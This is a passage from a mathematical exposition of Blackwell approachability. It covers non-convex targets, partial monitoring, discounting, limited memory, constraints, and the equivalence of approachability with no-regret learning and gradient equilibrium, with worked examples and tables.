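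The hardness proof translates formulas from the 3-SAT problem into games. Each formula consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Each clause becomes a triangle with one corner for each of its three terms, and x and "not x" become opposite vectors. The opponent picks a term from each clause. If the picks never include both a variable and its negation, they describe a satisfying assignment, and the sum grows without bound. If they include both, the player can alternate between the two clauses to make the vectors cancel.

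The difficulty comes from the number of dimensions. For any fixed dimension d, Le Roux and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm, though the degree of the polynomial is 2d + 2. The game with offered sets is also easier because the player only has to check each hull separately, which a linear program can do.

In the safety version, the player must keep the sum in a given bounded set. This problem is undecidable from some dimension onwards, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting point, even if the sets and the safe region are convex polytopes and the opponent's list contains only {0}. The proof builds a game that imitates a simple computer with two counters, in which the player can stay safe exactly when the computer never halts. A coordinate equal to 1/2ᵏ represents a counter with value k, so adding 1 means halving the coordinate. The opponent does the halving,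 and if they move the coordinate by any other non-zero amount, the player can escape to a place where staying safe is easy.

The proof uses a safe region that lacks part of its boundary. Le Roux and colleagues leave open the case where all the polytopes are closed and the case of low dimensions. They also consider a stricter version, in which the player must be able to stay safe from every starting point in the region. Checking a single round is enough, because a player who can always stay safe for one more round can do so forever. This version is coNP-complete for polytopes.

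A balancing game is decidable if it has finitely many rational vectors and a bounded region. The sum can reach only finitely many points in the region, so Bárány's deletion procedure ends after finitely many steps. In the undecidable games, the opponent picks from a continuum.

### The three theories and Blackwell's game

| | Balancing games | Attainability | Minkowski games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Rounds | Continuous | Rounds |
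| Order of moves | Pusher offers a vector, then Chooser picks its sign | Both act at once and revise their plans at set times | Each side names a set, and the other picks a vector from it |
| Mixing | No | Yes, and expected payoffs accumulate | No |
| When the player can keep the sum bounded | Always, if V is finite | When the origin is approachable | When the hull condition holds, for finite lists |

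Blackwell's game differs from all three because the players move simultaneously in each round and may choose their actions at random. The Minkowski condition still determines when the player can keep the sum of the realized payoffs bounded. If for every direction u the player has a pure action a with u·f(a, b) ≤ 0 for every b, the strategy with weights works without randomness.

If the condition fails, the opponent has an answer b(a) to each action a such that the convex hull of the vectors f(a, b(a)) does not contain the origin. Let w be the point of the hull nearest the origin. If the opponent picks one of its m actions uniformly at random in each round, it plays b(a) with probability 1/m, and each time it does, w·s increases by at least |w|². Whatever the player does, with probability one the opponent will eventually play b(a) enough times in a row to push the sum s out of any given bounded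 set.

The origin may still be approachable, as it is when both players choose −1 or 1 and the payoff is the product. If the player has to mix, even a positive margin δ does not keep the sum of the drawn payoffs bounded, but it keeps the sum short most of the time. Taking expectations in the inequality for |s + f(p, q)|² and summing over the rounds shows that the expected length of the sum, averaged over the rounds, is at most L²/(2δ).

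## What if the target is not convex, or the player sees only part of the play?

Blackwell's theorem assumes a convex target and a player who sees the payoff vector after every round. If the target is not convex, the nearest-point strategy still works for some sets, but there are others that the player cannot approach and the opponent cannot exclude. If the player cannot see the payoffs, even a convex target may be neither approachable nor excludable.

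### Non-convex targets

A point outside a non-convex set may have several nearest points in the set. Blackwell's sufficient condition lets the player use any one of them. A closed set S is a B-set if, for every point x outside S, there are a nearest point w of S and a mixed action p such that

(x − w)·(f(p, b) − w) ≤ 0 for every b.

The convergence proof for the nearest-point strategy uses convexity only to obtain this inequality in each round. Every B-set is therefore approachable, and Perchet gives the same bound of 2L/√T on the mean distance.

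Lehrer and Solan (2003), in *Excludability and Bounded Computational Capacity Strategies*, give an example with these payoffs.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player's first action | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| Player's second action | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The target is a V lying on its side. Its upper arm runs from the origin to (2, 2) and its lower arm from the origin to (1, −1). The first action's payoffs both lie on the line through the upper arm, and the second action's payoffs both lie on the line through the lower arm. The player therefore uses the first action when the nearest point of the target is on the upper arm, and the second when it is on the lower arm. If the average is to the left of the V, the nearest point is the corner, and the player mixes the two actions. At (−1, 0), for example, the player can use the first action with probability 2/5, which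 makes the first coordinate of the expected payoff 1/5 whatever the opponent does. The point (0.5, 0), between the arms, has a nearest point on each, and the player may choose either.

Neither arm is approachable on its own. An opponent who always plays right keeps the second coordinate at −1, away from the upper arm, and one who always plays left keeps it at 1 or more, away from the lower arm.

An approachable set need not be a B-set. For example, adding an isolated point to the V leaves it approachable, but the B-set condition can fail near that point. Hou proved in 1971 that a closed set is approachable exactly when it contains a B-set, and Telgarsky notes that Spinat later rediscovered the result.

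It is easier to see why an approachable set must contain a B-set if we state the B-set condition at points of the set itself. Take a point e of S and a ball that touches S at e and has no point of S in its interior, and let n be the vector from e to the centre of the ball. S is a B-set exactly when, for every such e and n, the player has a mixed action p with n·(f(p, b) − e) ≤ 0 for every b. This means the player can keep the average payoff from moving out of S into the ball.

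Perchet sketches Spinat's proof. It starts with an approachable closed subset of S, within reach of the payoffs, that contains no smaller approachable closed set. Suppose the condition fails at some point e of this subset. By the minimax theorem, the opponent has a mixed action q for which n·(f(p, q) − e) is positive for every p. Whenever the average comes close to e late in the game, the opponent can play q until the average is well inside the empty ball, a fixed distance from the subset. A successful strategy must therefore keep the average out of a neighbourhood of e in the long run. But then the player could approach the subset with that neighbourhood removed, which contradicts its minimality.

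### A set that neither side can secure

Telgarsky notes that Blackwell already knew of sets that are neither approachable nor excludable. The following game has one.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player's first action | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Player's second action | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The target S consists of two vertical segments, one from (1/2, 0) to (1/2, 1/4) and the other from (1, 1/4) to (1, 1).

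The player can put the average in S at round 2n, for any n. The player first uses the second action for n rounds and records y, the fraction of these rounds in which the opponent played right. If y is at most 1/2, the player switches to the first action for the other n rounds, and the average ends at (1/2, y/2). If y is larger, the player continues with the second action, and the average ends with first coordinate 1 and second coordinate more than 1/4. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the opponent cannot exclude S.

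But the player cannot keep the average near S. The two segments are 1/2 apart, and a single round late in the game hardly moves the average, so the average would eventually have to stay near one segment. If it stays near the right-hand segment, the opponent can play left forever, and the average leaves the segment as its second coordinate falls towards 0. If it stays near the left-hand segment, the opponent can play right forever. Every new payoff is then (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the second coordinate rises towards the first, which is about 1/2, and the average leaves that segment too.

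This S satisfies the response condition because the player can reply by mixing equally if the opponent plays right with probability at most 1/2, and by using the second action otherwise. So when the target set is not convex, having a good reply to every mixed action of the opponent is not enough to make the set approachable.

### When the player knows the length of the game

The player in this example succeeds if told in advance when the game will end. Blackwell introduced a weaker notion of approachability for this case. A set is weakly approachable if, for every ε > 0, the player has a strategy for each sufficiently long game that makes the expected distance from the final average to the set at most ε. The strategy may depend on the game's length, and the average need not be near the set until the last round. A set is weakly excludable if the opponent can weakly approach the region outside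 some fixed neighbourhood of it.

Blackwell conjectured that one of the two always holds, and Vieille (1992) proved it for every set, convex or not, in *Weak Approachability*. His proof replaces the repeated game with a differential game, in which both players steer a point in continuous time. The point starts at the origin and moves for one unit of time at velocity f(p, q), where p and q are the players' current mixed actions. The player's loss is the final distance from the point to S. Perchet (2011) explains in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* that a game of T rounds approximates this differential game with steps of length 1/T.

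A differential game of this kind has a value. If the value is zero, the player can make the final distance as small as desired in every long enough repeated game, so S is weakly approachable. If it is positive, the opponent can keep the final distance above half the value, so S is weakly excludable. The two-segment target is weakly approachable, since the player can use the second action until time 1/2 and then decide whether to keep using it.

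If the target set is convex and the player sees the payoffs, knowing the length of the game makes no difference. When the player cannot approach such a set, the opponent can exclude it by repeating one mixed action, and the same action works at every length.

### Signals instead of payoffs

A shopkeeper who names a price learns whether the customer buys, but not how much the customer would have paid. In a game with partial monitoring, the player likewise sees only a signal, and not the opponent's action or the payoff. The signal's probability distribution depends on both players' actions.

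Melvin Katz studied such games in a 1959 thesis that Blackwell supervised. In *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, he settled two extreme cases. If the signals reveal nothing about the opponent, a closed set is approachable exactly when the player has a single mixed action whose expected payoffs all lie in it. If the signal distributions for the different pairs of actions are linearly independent, the player can infer how often each pair occurred from the signal frequencies. A closed convex set is then approachable under the usual response condition.

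Between these extremes, the answer depends on how much the player could learn about a mixed action q of the opponent. For each action a of the player, q determines a distribution of signals. The flag of q is the list of these distributions, one for each a. The player never sees a flag directly, because each round gives one signal for one action. Two mixed actions with the same flag produce the same distribution of signals whatever the player does, so the player can never tell them apart.

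Perchet proved that a closed convex set S is approachable exactly when

for every flag μ there is a p such that f(p, q) is in S for every q whose flag is μ.

If the player sees the opponent's actions, each flag belongs to only one q, and the condition is the ordinary response condition. If the signals reveal nothing, there is only one flag, and the condition becomes Katz's.

Suppose the condition fails for a flag μ. Then for every p, some q with this flag puts the expected payoff at least δ away from S. The signals have the same distribution whichever mixed actions with flag μ the opponent uses, so the player's expected average mixed action over n rounds, p̄, is also the same. An opponent who knows the player's strategy can therefore compute p̄ and play the corresponding q in all n rounds. The expected average payoff is then f(p̄, q), which is at least δ from S.

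For the other direction, Perchet's strategy uses a finite list of mixed actions. If the player uses one of them in a noticeable share of the rounds, the strategy ensures that it is nearly the best answer to the average flag in those rounds. The average payoff over those rounds is then close to S, whichever q with that flag the opponent was using. The overall average payoff is a weighted average of these averages, so it is also close to S because S is convex.

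### A convex set that neither side can secure

When the condition fails, the opponent's q depends on n and on the player's strategy, so the argument does not show that the opponent can exclude S. Perchet gives a game in which the player receives no signal, the payoffs are single numbers, and the opponent cannot exclude S.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player's first action | 0 | 1 |
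| Player's second action | −1 | 0 |

The target is the interval from 0 to 1/2. Let x be the expected fraction of rounds in which the player uses the first action. Since the player sees nothing, x does not depend on the opponent's actions. Against an opponent who always plays left, the average payoff is about x − 1, which is 1 − x below the interval. Against one who always plays right, the average payoff is about x, which is x − 1/2 above the interval if x is more than 1/2. For every x, at least one of these distances is 1/4 or more, so the player cannot approach the interval.

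To prevent exclusion, the player alternates between the two actions in blocks of rounds, starting with the first action and making each block much longer than the last. The first action never gives a negative payoff and the second never gives a positive one, so the average is positive or very close to 0 after a block of the first and negative or very close to 0 after a block of the second. Late in the game the average changes very little each round, so it must pass close to 0 in between. It therefore keeps returning to the target, though the player never knows when.

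With visible payoffs, a convex set is approachable if every half-space containing it is approachable. This also fails here. Every half-line that contains the interval also contains 0 and either all the positive numbers or all the negative ones, so the player can approach it by repeating the first action or the second. But the player cannot switch between the two at the right moment, because that requires knowing on which side of the target the average lies.

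Vieille's theorem does not extend to games with hidden actions, because the interval is neither weakly approachable nor weakly excludable, even when the length of the game is announced. The opponent can still choose the bad column for the player's x, so the interval is not weakly approachable. But in a game of 2n rounds, the player can use the first action for n rounds and then guess the average payoff so far, u, by picking one of M equally spaced values at random. The guess is correct to within 1/M with probability 1/M. When it is, using the second action with probability u for the remaining rounds gives an average between about −u and 1 − u in the second half, so the overall average lies between about 0 and 1/2. The opponent cannot remove this chance of success, so the interval is not weakly excludable.

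In *On an unified framework for approachability in games with or without signals*, Perchet and Quincampoix found the first exact condition for approaching a set of any shape that covers hidden actions. They track the distribution of pairs of mixed actions and flags instead of the unseen payoffs, and apply a version of the B-set condition to these distributions. The distance between two distributions depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other.

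### Payoffs that are sets

Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2011), in *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring*, separate the problem of ambiguous payoffs from that of noisy signals. In their robust version of the game, the player sees the opponent's action, but each pair of actions gives a set F(a, b) of possible payoff vectors, and the player never learns which vector was the true payoff. The average payoff is therefore also a set, containing every average that takes one vector from each round's set. The player wants the distance between the target S and the farthest point of this set to tend to zero.

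In the diagonal game, for instance, suppose the first coordinate of each payoff is uncertain by up to 0.1 in either direction, so each payoff is a horizontal segment of length 0.2. The player cannot approach the diagonal robustly, but can approach the strip of points whose coordinates differ by at most 0.1.

A closed convex S is robustly approachable exactly when, for every q, the player has a p for which the whole set F(p, q) lies in S. This reduces to Blackwell's theorem if we count action pairs. The new vector payoff has one entry for each pair (a, b), equal to 1 for the pair that occurs and 0 for the others, so its average gives the frequency of each pair. The frequency vectors for which the average set lies in S form a convex target that satisfies the ordinary response condition.

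In a game with signals, the flag takes the place of the opponent's action, and the set contains every payoff compatible with the flag. The player must estimate the flag, and the set may depend on it non-linearly. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz give a strategy for games in which this dependence is piecewise linear. Their strategy needs a constant amount of computation per move, whereas earlier strategies typically used an ever finer grid of flags, which required computation that grew exponentially with the number of rounds.

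### How much hidden actions slow the player down

In *Online learning and Blackwell approachability with partial monitoring*, Kwon and Perchet (2017) found the best possible rates when the target is a polytope, meaning an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. The table compares these rates with earlier results, ignoring constant factors. The last column sets m, the player's number of actions, to 3 where the rate depends on it.

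| Strategy | Signals | Distance after T rounds | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perchet | Any | T^(−1/(m+3)) | 0.1 |
| Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz | Any | T^(−1/5) | 0.06 |
| Kwon and Perchet | Any | T^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| Kwon and Perchet | Distribution depends only on the opponent's action | T^(−1/2) | 0.001 |

The rate T^(−1/3) arises because the player must give up some payoff to get information. In a standard example, the player tries to guess which of two actions the opponent will choose, and gets no signal after a guess. A third action reveals the opponent's choice but counts as a wrong guess. The player wants to make no more mistakes, on average, than the better of the two fixed guesses. Using the third action in a fraction γ of the rounds adds at most γ to the average number of mistakes per round and leaves an estimation error of order 1/√(γT). These are of the same order when γ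 is T^(−1/3), so in a million rounds the player would use the third action about 10,000 times. No strategy for this game achieves a better rate.

If the signal's distribution depends only on the opponent's action, every action of the player is equally informative. The player can then learn without setting aside rounds to explore, and the convergence rate is the same as with full information.

To reach these rates, Kwon and Perchet divide the set of possible flags into finitely many polytopes and bound each coordinate of the payoff from above by a function that is linear in the flag on each polytope. This turns the problem into an ordinary approachability game in which estimated flags serve as payoffs and the target is a convex cone.

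### Discounted payoffs

Many economic models give later payoffs less weight. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, round k has weight proportional to δᵏ⁻¹, and the player wants the weighted average payoff to be near S. Carmona and Sabourian (2021) prove in *Approachability with Discounting* that the same closed convex sets are approachable as without discounting when δ is close enough to 1. The strategy may depend on δ but not on the desired accuracy.

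For a fixed δ, the distance generally does not shrink to zero, because the first round always has a weight of at least 1 − δ. The relevant quantity is the sum of the squared weights, which is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) in an infinitely long game. For δ = 0.99 this is 1/199, the same as for an ordinary average of 199 rounds.

Carmona and Sabourian prove that a strategy exists without constructing one. If the player knew the opponent's whole strategy, the response condition would let the player keep every expected payoff in S. They apply the minimax theorem to the whole repeated game, with the expected distance to S as the payoff, to obtain one strategy that works without this knowledge. The nearest-point strategy for weighted averages also works here. For expected payoffs, it keeps the distance to S within 2L times the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is about 0.14L for δ = 0.99 and 0.014L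 for δ = 0.9999.

### Limited memory

A player with bounded recall remembers only the last k rounds, for some fixed k. A finite automaton is more general because it can store older information in its fixed number of internal states. The strategy that restarts after every block of rounds shows that either kind of player can get within any chosen distance of an approachable convex set.

Lehrer and Solan proved that a player with bounded recall or a finite automaton can approach a closed set to within any chosen distance exactly when the set contains a convex approachable set. Otherwise, the opponent can exclude the set against every player with bounded recall. The sideways V is approachable with unlimited memory, but each of its convex subsets lies in one arm, and neither arm is approachable.

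The opponent can exploit a finite automaton by playing left until the average payoff within the current block is near (2, 2), the only point of the V compatible with always playing left. The opponent then plays right until the average within the new block is near (1, −1), and keeps alternating. If a block never ends, the average stays away from the V. If every block ends, the blocks become short compared with the whole game, because an automaton starts repeating a cycle of moves within a limited time. The opponent can then balance the time spent on each side to bring the overall average to (1.5, 0.5), about 0.71 from the V.

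A player with unlimited memory can avoid this. If the average is at (2, 2) and the opponent switches to right, the player keeps playing the first action, and the average moves down the upper arm to the origin. This takes twice as many rounds as have been played so far, which is longer than any fixed automaton can wait.

### Approaching one set without leaving another

A student may want to balance study and free time in the long run, but she will lose her scholarship if her average grade ever falls below some level. In *Approachability with Constraints*, Fournier, Kuperwasser and colleagues (2018) study a player who wants the average payoff to approach a set A while keeping it in a set D after every round.

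Two conditions are necessary. The player must be able to approach the part of A that lies in D, including the boundaries of both sets. The player also needs a safe action, whose payoff is in D whatever the opponent does, because the average after the first round is the first payoff. Fournier and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient if D is convex and open (it contains none of its boundary).

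Their strategy follows an ordinary approaching strategy but switches to the safe action whenever the next round could take the average out of D. The approaching strategy uses only the record of the other rounds. Each safe round moves the running sum inwards by at least a fixed amount, while the other rounds can push it outwards by only about √T in total. The player therefore needs the safe action in only about √T of the first T rounds, and the average still approaches A at the usual rate.

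The result fails if D includes its boundary, as the following game shows. A is the origin and D is the set of points whose first coordinate is zero or more.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player's first action | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Player's second action | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Player's third action | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The first action is safe, and the player can approach the origin by tossing a fair coin to choose between the other two, risky actions. But the safe action keeps the first coordinate at 0, so the player builds up no margin. If the opponent also tosses a fair coin, the first use of either risky action takes the average out of D with probability 1/2. When D is not convex, Fournier and colleagues give sufficient but not necessary conditions for success and leave the general case open.

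## Why is approachability equivalent to learning without regret?

The investor who compares herself with a hundred fixed portfolios faces a problem of learning without regret, in which a player makes many decisions and wants to do nearly as well as the best fixed decision in hindsight. James Hannan found the first strategy for such problems in the 1950s, and Blackwell pointed out in his 1954 talk that approachability gives another. Abernethy and colleagues proved that approachability and learning without regret are equally powerful by showing how to convert an algorithm for either problem into one for the other. They write that many researchers had regarded approachability as strictly more powerful.

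### The regret vector

Suppose the player has K actions, and action i pays g(i, b), a number between 0 and 1, when the opponent plays b. A player who has seen b can work out what every other action would have paid. If the player uses the mixed action p, its expected payoff is g(p, b), and the regret vector r of the round has K entries:

rᵢ = g(i, b) − g(p, b).

Let R be the sum of the regret vectors over the first T rounds. Its entry Rᵢ is how much more the player would have earned by playing action i in every round, and the regret is the largest entry. The player learns without regret if the limit of the regret divided by T is at most zero, whatever the opponent does. This happens exactly when the average regret vector, R/T, approaches the set S of vectors with no positive entries.

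S satisfies the response condition in every such game. If the opponent plays q, the player replies with the action with the highest expected payoff against q. No other action does better, so no entry of the expected regret vector is positive. S is therefore approachable by Blackwell's theorem.

### Regret matching

The nearest-point strategy takes a simple form for this target. As in the earlier quadrant game, the direction is R⁺, which keeps the positive entries of R and has 0 everywhere else. The player needs a mixed action p with R⁺·r ≤ 0 for every b, and

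R⁺·r = R₁⁺g(1, b) + … + R_K⁺g(K, b) − (R₁⁺ + … + R_K⁺) g(p, b).

Dividing the right side by R₁⁺ + … + R_K⁺ turns it into a difference of two expected payoffs. The first belongs to the mixed action whose probabilities are proportional to the positive regrets, and the second belongs to p. If the player chooses p to be that mixed action, the difference is zero for every b. The rule is therefore

pᵢ = Rᵢ⁺/(R₁⁺ + … + R_K⁺).

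Hart and Mas-Colell call it regret matching. When no regret is positive, the player may play any action. The player can find p without solving a game or even knowing which actions the opponent has.

The quadrant game is the two-action case. Suppose the first action has payoff 1 against right and 0 against left, and the second has payoff 1 against left and 0 against right. A player who uses the first action against left has regret 0 about that action and 1 about the second, which gives the vector (0, 1) in the game's table. The other three entries follow in the same way. The rule p = u₁/(u₁ + u₂) is regret matching.

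Here is one update with three actions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret so far | 3 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Payoff this round | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Payoff minus the player's 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| New regret | 2.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| New probability | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The player's expected payoff is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. This round's regret vector is perpendicular to the vector of earlier positive regrets, since 3 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.6 = 0. Action 2 was the best in this round, but the player gives it little weight because its cumulative regret is still small.

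Each entry of r is between −1 and 1, so the length of r is at most √K. Because S is a cone, the running sum stays within distance √(KT) of S. No entry of R can exceed this distance, so the regret is at most √(KT). If the player draws actions from p, the randomness changes every entry of R by the same amount, typically no more than about √T/2.

### Turning a learner into a strategy

Regret matching uses approachability to solve one regret problem. It is less obvious that learning without regret can solve approachability problems, because a general target set has nothing to do with comparing actions. Abernethy and colleagues start from online linear optimisation, a broader form of learning without regret. In each round, a learner picks a point θₜ from a closed, bounded convex set Θ, then sees a loss vector cₜ and incurs the loss cₜ·θₜ. The regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the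 best fixed point of Θ. The game with K actions is the case in which Θ is the set of mixed actions and each loss is a payoff with its sign reversed.

Martin Zinkevich's online gradient descent is a simple algorithm for this problem. The learner moves from θₜ to θₜ − ηcₜ, where η is a fixed step size, and then to the nearest point of Θ. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never takes the learner farther from any point θ of the set, so

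|θₜ₊₁ − θ|² ≤ |θₜ − θ|² − 2η cₜ·(θₜ − θ) + η²|cₜ|².

Let D be the largest distance from the starting point to a point of Θ, and let G be the greatest length of a cost vector. Summing over the T rounds gives a regret bound of D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, which equals DG√T when η = D/(G√T).

To connect regret with distance, suppose first that the target is a closed convex cone C. Its polar cone C° consists of all vectors θ with θ·z ≤ 0 for every z in C. For the quadrant of points with no positive coordinates, the polar cone is the quadrant of points with no negative coordinates. The distance from any point x to C is

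the largest value of θ·x over all θ in C° with |θ| ≤ 1.

To see this, let w be the point of C nearest to x. Every such θ satisfies θ·w ≤ 0, so θ·x ≤ θ·(x − w) ≤ |x − w|. If x is outside C, the unit vector pointing from w to x is in the polar cone and perpendicular to w, so it attains the bound.

The player now lets a learner choose the directions. Θ is the set of vectors in C° of length at most 1, and each round has three steps.

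1. The learner picks a direction θₜ from Θ.
2. The half-space oracle returns a mixed action p with θₜ·f(p, b) ≤ 0 for every b, and the player uses it.
3. The player sees the payoff vₜ and gives the learner the cost vector −vₜ.

The learner pays −θₜ·vₜ, so it does well if the payoffs stick out of the cone in the direction it picked. The oracle prevents this, and the learner's total cost is therefore never negative. By the distance formula, the best fixed direction in hindsight has a total cost of −T times the distance from the average payoff to C. The regret is the difference between these two costs, which gives

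distance ≤ regret/T.

A learner with little regret forces the average payoff towards the cone, because otherwise some fixed direction would have had a much lower loss in hindsight. If the learner uses gradient descent from the origin, D is 1 and G is L, so the average payoff is at most L/√T from the cone. The nearest-point strategy guarantees the same bound for cones.

If S is bounded but not a cone, Abernethy and colleagues add a coordinate equal to 1 to every payoff and replace S with the cone generated by the points (1, s) for s in S. A vector (−c, u) is in the polar of this cone exactly when u·s ≤ c for every s in S. The learner therefore chooses both the direction u and the offset c of a half-space that contains S.

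The extra coordinate shortens distances. If S is the single number 1 and the average payoff is 0, the distance is 1, but the point (1, 0) is only 0.71 from the line through (1, 1). By similar triangles, the true distance is at most 1 + ‖S‖ times the distance to the cone, where ‖S‖ is the greatest length of a point in S. The conversion therefore gives

distance ≤ (1 + ‖S‖) × regret/T.

The factor falls to 2 if the extra coordinate is ‖S‖ instead of 1, as in the version Shimkin describes.

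### Turning a strategy into a learner

For the opposite conversion, suppose we have an approachability algorithm and want to solve an online linear optimisation problem over Θ. A regret vector with one entry for each point of Θ would usually be infinitely long. Abernethy and colleagues use a payoff with just one more entry than the cost vector:

f(θ, c) = (c·θ, −c).

The inner product of this payoff with (1, θ′) is c·θ − c·θ′, the regret for not having picked θ′. The payoff therefore determines the regret against every θ′ in Θ. The target is the set of vectors whose inner product with (1, θ′) is zero or less for every θ′ in Θ. It satisfies the response condition, because a player who knows c can pick the θ that minimises c·θ.

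This target is a cone, and its polar cone consists of the vectors α(1, θ′) with α ≥ 0 and θ′ in Θ. When the approachability algorithm chooses the direction α(1, θ′), the learner picks θ′. The inner product of the next payoff with this direction is then α(c·θ′ − c·θ′) = 0 for every c, so the learner needs no separate oracle.

By the distance formula, the average payoff's inner product with (1, θ′) is at most its distance from the target times the length of (1, θ′). If ‖Θ‖ is the greatest length of a point in Θ, it follows that

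regret/T ≤ (1 + ‖Θ‖) × distance.

Each conversion calls the other algorithm once per round and multiplies its bound by a factor that does not grow with T. Regret of order √T therefore corresponds to a distance of order 1/√T in both conversions. A general game still requires a half-space oracle, because the learning algorithm can choose a direction but has no information about the player's actions.

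### Working with the support function

Shimkin avoids the extra coordinate by using the earlier formula for the distance from x to S, the largest value of u·x − h(u), now taken over all u of length at most 1. The learner again picks a direction uₜ, but pays

φₜ(uₜ) = h(uₜ) − uₜ·vₜ.

This cost is convex in uₜ but not linear, so the player needs a learner for convex costs. The half-space oracle keeps φₜ(uₜ) at least zero, and the best fixed direction in hindsight again has a total cost of −T times the distance. The distance is therefore at most regret/T, with no factor for the size of S.

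Gradient descent works here too. The learner finds the point sₜ of S farthest in the direction uₜ, adds a small multiple of vₜ − sₜ to uₜ, and shortens the result to length 1 if it is longer. If S is the hull of a finite list of points, finding sₜ only requires comparing inner products, whereas the nearest-point strategy requires a projection. Let M be the largest distance between a possible payoff and a point of S. Shimkin's bound for gradient descent is about 5.7M/√T, which is weaker than the bound of M/√T for the nearest-point strategy.

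Blackwell's own strategy also fits this scheme. In every round it uses the direction that would have had the lowest total loss so far, a method called follow the leader, which can have large regret. Suppose the target is the number 0 and the payoffs are −1, 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on. The running sum alternates between −1 and 1, so the average tends to 0. But from the second round on, the learner's direction always has the opposite sign to the next payoff, and the loss is 2 each time. The regret after T rounds is about 2T, so the bound on the distance is useless even though the strategy has succeeded.

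Shimkin repairs the argument by adding a penalty of ½√t·|u|² to the total loss that the learner minimises after t rounds. The penalty shortens u without changing its direction. In the example, the length of u after t rounds is 1/√t, so the learner's loss in the next round is 2/√t, and these losses add up to only about 4√T. Since the length of u has no effect on which action the oracle returns, the player behaves as before. Both regret figures therefore apply to the same play, and the smaller one is enough to prove that the average approaches the target.

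### What the conversions lose

The equivalence preserves the bounds' dependence on T, but not necessarily their dependence on the number of actions. In a game with K actions, approachability in Euclidean distance gives regret of order √(KT), while the best algorithms achieve order √(T log K). Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization*, attribute the gap to Blackwell's use of Euclidean distance. If the regret against each of the K actions is 5, the overall regret is 5, but the Euclidean distance from R to the target is 5√K. A strategy that reduces this distance is therefore partly optimizing something other than regret.

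They replace it with the largest difference in any coordinate. The distance from R to the target is then exactly the regret, if that is positive, and it equals

the largest value of θ·R over all θ with non-negative entries that add up to at most 1.

The argument for cones still applies, but the learner now picks θ from this set. A suitable learner gives action i a weight proportional to exp(ηRᵢ), and the half-space oracle returns a mixed action with the same proportions. For the new regrets in the table, (2.8, 0.3, 1.6), and η = 1, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.06 and 0.22, compared with 0.60, 0.06 and 0.34 under regret matching.

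The logarithm comes from following the sum of the terms exp(ηRᵢ), which starts at K. One round multiplies the sum by the weighted average of exp(ηrᵢ), with the probabilities pᵢ as weights. The same weighted average of the numbers rᵢ is zero, and these numbers lie in an interval of length 1. By an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, the sum therefore grows by a factor of at most exp(η²/8). After T rounds, no single term can exceed K·exp(η²T/8), so

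regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

With the best η, this bound is √(T ln K/2). For 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, it is about 186. The bound for regret matching is about 3,160, nearly a third of the most the player could earn. But the player has to choose η, and the best value depends on T, while regret matching has no parameters to set.

The choice of distance cannot change which sets are approachable, because in K dimensions the length of a vector is at most √K times its largest entry. It does affect how fast the player approaches the set, and the effect is larger when the player makes many comparisons. Dann and colleagues give an example in which the player picks a point p in the n-dimensional unit ball and incurs a loss of p·ℓ for a loss vector ℓ. The player wants no regret compared with applying any fixed rotation or reflection to every point picked. There are infinitely many of these, so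 even a bound that grows with the logarithm of their number is no help.

Dann and colleagues solve this by storing the n² averages of the products pⱼℓₖ instead of a list of regrets. The regret for each rotation is a linear function of these averages, and the largest regret serves as the distance. They call such a measure a pseudonorm, because it can be zero for a nonzero vector and can change when the vector reverses direction. Their general theorem gives regret of order n√T in this example, however many rotations the player considers. They also show that an efficient learner exists if one can compute the regret efficiently from the record of play.

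### Gradient equilibrium

In June 2026, Lee, Haghtalab, Jordan and Tibshirani extended the equivalence to a different goal, gradient equilibrium, in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*. In each round, a player picks any d-dimensional vector θₜ as a decision, then learns the gradient gₜ of that round's loss function at θₜ. The decisions achieve gradient equilibrium if the average of g₁, …, g_T tends to zero. For a forecaster whose loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the forecast minus the outcome, so gradient equilibrium means that the forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average.

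Gradient equilibrium and low regret need not go together, even though the gradient of a single smooth loss is zero at its minimum. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani showed this in 2025, when they introduced gradient equilibrium. Suppose the loss is |θ| in every round, with gradient 1 for positive θ and −1 for negative θ.

- A player who picks 1/√t in round t has an average loss that tends to 0, so the average regret vanishes. But every gradient is 1, and so is their average.
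- A player who alternates between 1 and −1 has an average gradient that tends to 0, but loses 1 in every round when always picking 0 would have cost nothing.

Some condition on the losses is necessary, because a linear loss has the same gradient whatever the player decides. Requiring every loss to have a minimum is not enough, because an opponent who may choose any loss |θ − y| can always put y above the player's decision θ and keep the gradient at −1. It is sufficient that every gradient g has length at most L and that, for some h, θ·g ≥ 0 whenever |θ| ≥ h. At such decisions, moving against the gradient never leads directly away from the origin. Losses with this property are called restorative, and they need not be convex.

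Gradient descent with a fixed step size η achieves gradient equilibrium for restorative losses. If the player starts at the origin, the decision after T rounds is −η times the sum of the gradients. The average gradient therefore tends to zero exactly when the decisions grow more slowly than T. In each round,

|θₜ₊₁|² = |θₜ|² − 2η θₜ·gₜ + η²|gₜ|² ≤ |θₜ|² + 2ηLh + η²L²,

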